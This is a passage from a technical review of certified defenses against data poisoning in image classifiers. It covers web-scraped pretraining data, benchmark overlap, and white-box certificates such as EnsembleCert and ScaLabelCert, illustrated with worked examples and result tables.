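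The way companies collect pretraining data makes these attacks plausible. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) compares three large collection systems. LAION produced 5.85 billion image–text pairs by filtering web pages with CLIP, DataComp starts from 12.8 billion candidate pairs, and DINOv2's system selected 142 million images from 1.2 billion. All three take most of their material from unvetted websites. DINOv2 does not use captions, so an attacker cannot mislabel images, but its system selects web images that resemble those in known datasets such as ImageNet. An attacker could try to get poisoned images selected by making them resemble images in those datasets.

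Researchers have proposed defenses for use before, during and after pretraining. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned samples have unusually few close neighbors among CLIP's features, so standard outlier detection can find them. Their method can clean a dataset the size of CC3M in 15 minutes on four GPUs. Gupta and Passerone trained classifiers to recognize poisoned images before pretraining, and tested them on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) proposes a change to the pretraining method, and *Assimilation Matters* (2025) proposes a way to detect backdoors in the finished model.

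However, detecting known attacks does not guarantee protection against new ones. Gupta and Passerone's detectors also rely on features from ImageBind, another pretrained encoder that the defender would have to trust. Wang, Zou and Jia leave certification with a compromised encoder to future work. Classifiers built on several encoders could vote, so that one compromised encoder could not decide the result. This would help only if the encoders were trained on separate data, but LAION and DataComp both draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

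### Test images that the encoder has already seen

Pretraining data may also include benchmark images, which could make few-shot classifiers look more accurate than they would be on new tasks. OpenAI checked CLIP's training data for such overlap. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) reports that the check found about 5% overlap with CIFAR-100, the source of CIFAR-FS, and that this overlap improved CLIP's accuracy. The check found no significant overlap with ImageNet. Outsiders cannot fully repeat it because OpenAI has not released the data.

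The overlap is probably much larger for DINOv2 and tieredImageNet. Oquab and colleagues removed near-copies of benchmark test images from their web data, but they also included ImageNet's training set in the pretraining data. tieredImageNet's test images appear to come from that training set, because both datasets average about 1,281 images per class. DINOv2 was therefore probably pretrained on most of the test images, though without labels.

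Overlap with the pretraining data is unlikely to explain the differences between FCert, DPA and nearest neighbors, because all three use the same features. It matters more for their absolute accuracies, which may be lower on images unlike anything in that data.

Overlap between the pretraining data and the task's training data can also weaken the guarantee. If a defender uses DINOv2 to classify ImageNet, the same images train both the encoder and the classifier. The certificate covers changes made to the classifier's copy after pretraining. If an attacker had poisoned the images before Meta collected them, the poison could have changed the encoder and therefore the features of every image in the task.

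## Certificates that look inside the base classifiers and need fewer partitions

In an April 2026 workshop paper, Mohgaonkar and colleagues try to certify robustness to large attacks with few partitions, instead of using better features to make more partitions possible. DPA's certificate is black-box: it uses only the votes and assumes that one poisoned sample is enough to change any one vote. With ten partitions, this limits the radius to five, even if each base classifier trains on thousands of images and could withstand dozens of poisoned ones. A white-box certificate also uses knowledge of how each base classifier learns from its data.

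Mohgaonkar and colleagues call their white-box method EnsembleCert. For every base classifier and every class, the defender computes how many labels in the partition an attacker would have to flip to make the classifier vote for that class. From these counts, the defender finds the fewest total flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. The certified radius is one less than that total. The guarantee covers only label flipping and, like that of SS-DPA, assumes the images are clean.

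### An example with five classifiers

Suppose five base classifiers vote on a photograph of a truck, and "truck" wins all ties. The table shows each classifier's vote and the smallest number of label flips that would change it.

| Classifier | Vote | Flips to make it vote "car" | Flips to make it vote "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | truck | 4 | 9 |
| B | truck | 7 | 5 |
| C | truck | 8 | 6 |
| D | car | 0 | 5 |
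| E | ship | 2 | 0 |

"Truck" has three votes and the other classes have one each, so DPA certifies a radius of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If one flip could change any vote, two flips could turn two "truck" votes into "car" votes.

According to the table, changing two "truck" votes to "car" takes at least 4 + 7 = 11 flips. The attacker can instead use six flips, four to change A from "truck" to "car" and two to change E from "ship" to "car". "Car" then wins by three votes to two. No attack with fewer than six flips succeeds, so the certified radius is 5 instead of 1.

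The best attack changes the vote of a classifier that had not voted for "truck". EnsembleCert therefore needs the amount of poisoning required to change the vote of every base classifier, not only of those that voted for the winner.

### Finding the cheapest attack on a large ensemble

With 1,000 base classifiers and ten classes, there are 10^1000 possible sets of votes, far too many to check. Mohgaonkar and colleagues make the search manageable by considering one rival class at a time and requiring only that it overtake the current winner. In the example, the fewest flips that let "ship" overtake "truck" is nine, which change A to "car" and B to "ship". "Truck" then has one vote, while "car" and "ship" have two each. The ensemble may now predict "car" instead of "ship", depending on the tie-breaking rule, but it no longer predicts "truck". Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the minimum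 number of flips over all rivals is the same as if each rival had to beat every other class.

For each rival, the problem is now a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items with different weights and values. Each item is a change to one classifier's vote. Its weight is the number of flips it requires, and its value is how much it reduces the winner's lead over the rival. Changing a vote for the winner into a vote for the rival reduces the lead by 2. Changing it to whichever other class requires the fewest flips reduces the lead by 1, as does changing a vote for some other class into a vote for the rival. The attacker can make at most one change per classifier and wants the set of changes that reduces the lead by enough with the fewest total flips.

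A program can solve this by going through the classifiers one at a time and recording the fewest flips needed for each possible reduction. In the example, the leading class's lead over "car" has to fall by 3, from two votes ahead to one vote behind. After E and A, the fewest flips are 2 for a reduction of 1, 4 for a reduction of 2 and 6 for a reduction of 3. B and C do not lower any of these numbers. The number of steps is proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of partitions.

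This is still much slower than counting votes. On CIFAR-10, certifying a test image took about five seconds on average with 50 partitions and just under two minutes with 500, including the time to compute the costs for the base classifiers.

### How ScaLabelCert counts the flips

EnsembleCert can use any method that gives valid costs for the base classifiers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues developed one such method, ScaLabelCert, which relies on a mathematical connection between very wide neural networks and kernel methods. A kernel method classifies an input by its similarity to the training samples, which it measures with a function called a kernel.

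For neural networks, the relevant function is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a small training step on one image would also change the network's output for another image. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays the same throughout training. Training the network with a particular classification loss is then equivalent to training a support vector machine (SVM) with this kernel. For two classes labeled +1 and −1, the prediction for a test image t is the sign of

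Σ αᵢ · yᵢ · Q(t, i)

where yᵢ is the label of training image i, Q(t, i) is its similarity to the test image, and αᵢ is a weight between 0 and a limit C that the defender sets.

In general, flipping one label changes all the weights, which makes the best attack hard to find. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) introduced LabelCert, which finds this attack exactly with mixed-integer programming, a general technique for optimization with yes-or-no choices. LabelCert works only for small training sets, and Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at two classes and 20 to 40 labels.

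ScaLabelCert avoids the difficulty by making C very small, which is a form of strong regularization because it limits the influence of each image. The SVM chooses its weights to minimize

−Σ αᵢ + ½ Σ Σ αᵢ · αⱼ · yᵢ · yⱼ · Q(i, j)

The slope of this expression with respect to αᵢ is at most C · Σ |Q(i, j)| − 1, where the sum runs over all training images j. If C is small enough that this bound is never positive, increasing a weight never makes the result worse. Every weight can therefore take its maximum value C, whatever the labels are. The prediction then depends only on the sum of yᵢ · Q(t, i).

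The attacker's best strategy is now to flip the labels with the largest positive contributions first. Suppose that five training images contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2 to the sum, for a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the first reduces the total to 2. Flipping one of the 3s as well reduces it to −4 and changes the prediction. No other single flip would reduce the total by more than the first, so the attacker needs at least two flips and the certified radius is 1.

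Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that this classifier is a weighted form of nearest neighbors, in which every training image votes for its own label and images more similar to the test image have more weight. A single model trained on CIFAR-10 is in this sense already a vote among 50,000 images, and flipping one label changes only one vote. This helps explain how the classifier can have a large certified radius without partitions.

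The same approach works for kernel regression, which corresponds to a wide network trained to minimize squared error. The influence of each label is then an entry of

(Q + λI)⁻¹ · Q(t)

where Q contains the similarities between training images, Q(t) contains their similarities to the test image, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of regularization. None of these quantities depends on the labels, so the influences are fixed for any value of λ. But the defender has to compute the similarity of every pair of training images. For all of CIFAR-10 that would be 2.5 billion values, which is why Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested unpartitioned kernel regression only on a smaller task.

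### Which parts are exact

For a single kernel classifier, ScaLabelCert gives the exact number of label flips the prediction can withstand, even with more than two classes. An ensemble is harder because EnsembleCert needs the minimum number of label flips that would make each base classifier vote for a particular class. With more than two classes, computing this number exactly is NP-hard.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore compute a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the number of flips needed for the chosen class to overtake the classifier's current prediction, even if a third class ends up ahead of both. The upper bound is the number of flips in an actual attack, which repeatedly flips the most damaging label until the chosen class wins. A radius computed from the lower bounds is always valid. In the experiments, the two bounds led to almost the same radius, so using the lower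 one shrinks the radius very little.

Networks and kernel methods are exactly equivalent only at infinite width. If a network's narrowest layer has width w, its output differs from the kernel method's by at most order ln(w)/√w, with high probability. This quantity falls slowly, from about 0.22 at width 1,000 to 0.014 at width one million, and the bound also contains an unknown constant. A certificate for the infinitely wide network therefore does not strictly apply to a finite one. A defender can avoid this gap by using the kernel method as the classifier.

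For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation on top of Levine and Feizi's SimCLR features. The neural tangent kernel of such a network is, apart from constants, the inner product of two feature vectors, so the infinitely wide network is equivalent to a regularized linear classifier, the same general kind that SS-DPA uses. For MNIST, they used RotNet features and a wide network with one convolutional layer.

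### Large certificates from ten partitions

The table compares the medians for kernel regression with those of SS-DPA, which uses the same encoders but certifies its predictions with DPA's black-box formula. The last column shows the largest radius that a black-box certificate could give with the same number of partitions.

| Dataset | Method | Partitions | Median certified robustness (label flips) | Black-box limit |
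|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EnsembleCert, λ = 100 | 10 | 219 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | EnsembleCert, λ = 100 | 1,000 | 173 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | SS-DPA | 1,000 | 392 | 500 |
| MNIST | EnsembleCert, λ = 0.1 | 12 | 356 | 6 |
| MNIST | EnsembleCert, λ = 0.1 | 1,200 | 82 | 600 |
| MNIST | SS-DPA | 1,200 | 485 | 600 |

With ten partitions on CIFAR-10, the white-box certificate is more than 40 times the largest possible black-box certificate. If all ten base classifiers agree, an attacker must change five or six of their votes. A radius of 219 then means that changing each vote takes about 40 label flips on average, out of the 5,000 labels in a partition. DPA's assumption that one flip is enough is far too pessimistic for these classifiers.

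For kernel regression with this much regularization, fewer partitions also gave larger medians. On CIFAR-10, the median was about 27% higher with 10 partitions than with 1,000, and on MNIST it was more than four times as high with 12 as with 1,200. As the partitions become smaller, it takes fewer flips to change each base classifier. Eventually one flip is enough, and the white-box certificate is then no better than the black-box one.

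The SVM behaved somewhat differently. On CIFAR-10, its median stayed about the same as the number of partitions increased, until the white-box and black-box certificates met. On MNIST, the median fell sharply at first and then leveled off.

Single models did even better than ensembles of the same kind. Without partitions, the SVM on CIFAR-10 still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set. In telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, a single kernel regression model kept almost 80% certified accuracy at the attack size where the best ensemble, with ten partitions, fell to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the same pattern when they certified linear classifiers with Rosenfeld and colleagues' method of randomly flipping labels.

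They report clean accuracy only in graphs, so the loss in accuracy is hard to compare with SS-DPA's. In cross-validation on CIFAR-10, the SVM's accuracy was constant for all sufficiently small values of C, and they describe this accuracy as competitive with that at larger values.

### Are fewer partitions really better?

Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees do not require very large numbers of partitions. Their results support this for base classifiers that are hard to poison. But their comparison of 10 and 1,000 partitions uses the same base learner for both, and a defender with more partitions may prefer a different learner.

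SS-DPA with 1,000 partitions had a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 173 for EnsembleCert, even though both use the same encoder and linear classifiers. For a given set of votes, the white-box radius is never smaller than the black-box one, so the votes of the kernel regression classifiers must have been much more divided. In the comparisons on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the ensemble with many partitions still has the highest median.

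The two papers define the median differently. Levine and Feizi require half of the whole test set to be both correctly classified and certified. Mohgaonkar and colleagues require half of the correctly classified images to have certified predictions, which is 45% of the test set if clean accuracy is 90%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), a poster on the same work, instead requires half of all test predictions to be robust, whether or not they are correct. Both of Mohgaonkar's definitions are less demanding than Levine and Feizi's, so EnsembleCert's medians would be the same or lower under Levine and Feizi's definition. The difference in definitions therefore cannot explain SS-DPA's advantage.

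The fixed value of λ is a more likely explanation. Kernel regression adds up the similarities from all the training images while λ stays the same, so a value of 100 has much more effect on a classifier with 50 images than on one with 5,000. Very strong regularization also makes the classifier add up the similarities for each class with little correction for how many images the class has. In a partition of 50 CIFAR-10 images, a class has five images on average, with a standard deviation of about two, or 40% of the average, so some classes may have an advantage because they have more images. With 5,000 images per partition, the standard deviation is only about 4% of the average. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not test this explanation. A fairer comparison would choose the best λ for each number of partitions.

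Their results show that the strength of regularization can reverse the trend. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. With weak regularization, a few flipped labels can change a base classifier even if its partition is large, so DPA's assumption is nearly correct and the white-box certificate adds little.

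Levine and Feizi's ensembles could not certify any CIFAR-10 image at 1,000 flips, but only because they used at most 1,000 partitions, which limited the certificates to 500 flips. With 5,000 partitions, the limit would be 2,500, although each classifier would learn from only ten labels. On the digits 1 and 7, Levine and Feizi got their strongest result with the largest possible number of partitions.

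A comparison on a two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML also suggests that black-box ensembles can compete with exact certificates. Gosch and colleagues tested their partitioned ensemble against LabelCert. When the attacker could flip 5% of the labels, certified accuracy was 66.5% for the ensemble and 68.7% for LabelCert, a difference well within the variation between runs. At 10%, it was 36.2% for the ensemble and 32.6% for LabelCert. LabelCert's certificate is exact for the model it certifies, but a different model can still be more robust.

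### White-box certificates for general poisoning

ScaLabelCert works because flipping a label does not change how similar the images are. An attacker who can insert images can design one that closely resembles the test image and therefore has a large influence on the prediction. In kernel regression, the inserted image also changes the influence of all the other training images. If the defender trains a SimCLR encoder on the same images, the inserted image changes the encoder too.

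Some white-box methods cover changes to the inputs. The nearest-neighbor certificate of Jia and colleagues, for example, relies on how the classifier counts votes and covers inserted images. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the neural tangent kernel to certify wide graph neural networks against poisoned input features. Like LabelCert, it uses mixed-integer programming.

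A more general approach follows the training process. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes an interval for each of a network's weights that contains every value an attack could produce. After each batch of training samples, the method works out how far poisoned samples in that batch could move the weights, adds the uncertainty from earlier batches, and updates the intervals. After training, it certifies a prediction if the predicted class has the highest score for every combination of weights within the intervals. The method covers inserted and deleted samples if the defender clips the gradients, which limits how much any one sample can change the weights. It usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

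The intervals can be very loose. For each weight, the calculation assumes that the attacker has chosen the most damaging samples for that weight, although no single attack could do this for all weights at once. It also allows the full number of poisoned samples in every batch, not just in the training set as a whole. The intervals get looser with each training step and with the depth of the network, and are especially loose with more than two classes. The defender often has to use larger batches or train for fewer passes than usual to get useful guarantees.

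Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with DPA on MNIST under label flipping, and found no setting in which theirs certified more. It did better on a two-class medical task, where they adjusted the last layers of a network that detects abnormalities in retinal scans. They assumed an attacker might poison the scans of one disease, which made up 3,000 of the 6,000 images in each batch. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until the attacker could mislabel about 600 images per batch. The guarantees were weaker if the attacker could also change the images arbitrarily.

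Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the same bounds on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier trained for two passes over the SimCLR features. ScaLabelCert certified more label flips than these bounds did at every clipping level they tried, although the two classifiers were not identical. They then used the gradient-based bounds in EnsembleCert with a small number of partitions. The bounds do not show which class a poisoned classifier would vote for, so EnsembleCert has to assume that the same amount of poisoning could switch the vote to any other class. The certified accuracy was still much higher than with the black-box formula. Using these bounds also gives a strict guarantee for networks of finite width, although the computation was too slow for large ensembles.

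Exact certification against general poisoning is so far possible only for very small problems. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, express the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. The attacker may replace samples with arbitrary ones, but each replacement takes the original sample's place in the training order. They tested only models with a single linear layer, on datasets of 80 to 320 training samples. On a dataset of 100 samples, with a one-hour time limit, they could prove that they had found the best label-flipping attack only for fewer than six flips. The earlier interval methods could not guarantee any accuracy above zero in these experiments.

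White-box bounds and partitions could also be combined against general poisoning. If a hash assigns each inserted image to one partition, the defender could use gradient-based bounds to calculate how many insertions each base classifier withstands, and combine these numbers as EnsembleCert does for label flips. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes the two approaches as complementary and suggests combining them in future research. The base classifiers would need features from a trusted outside encoder or from their own partition, not from an encoder trained on all the images.
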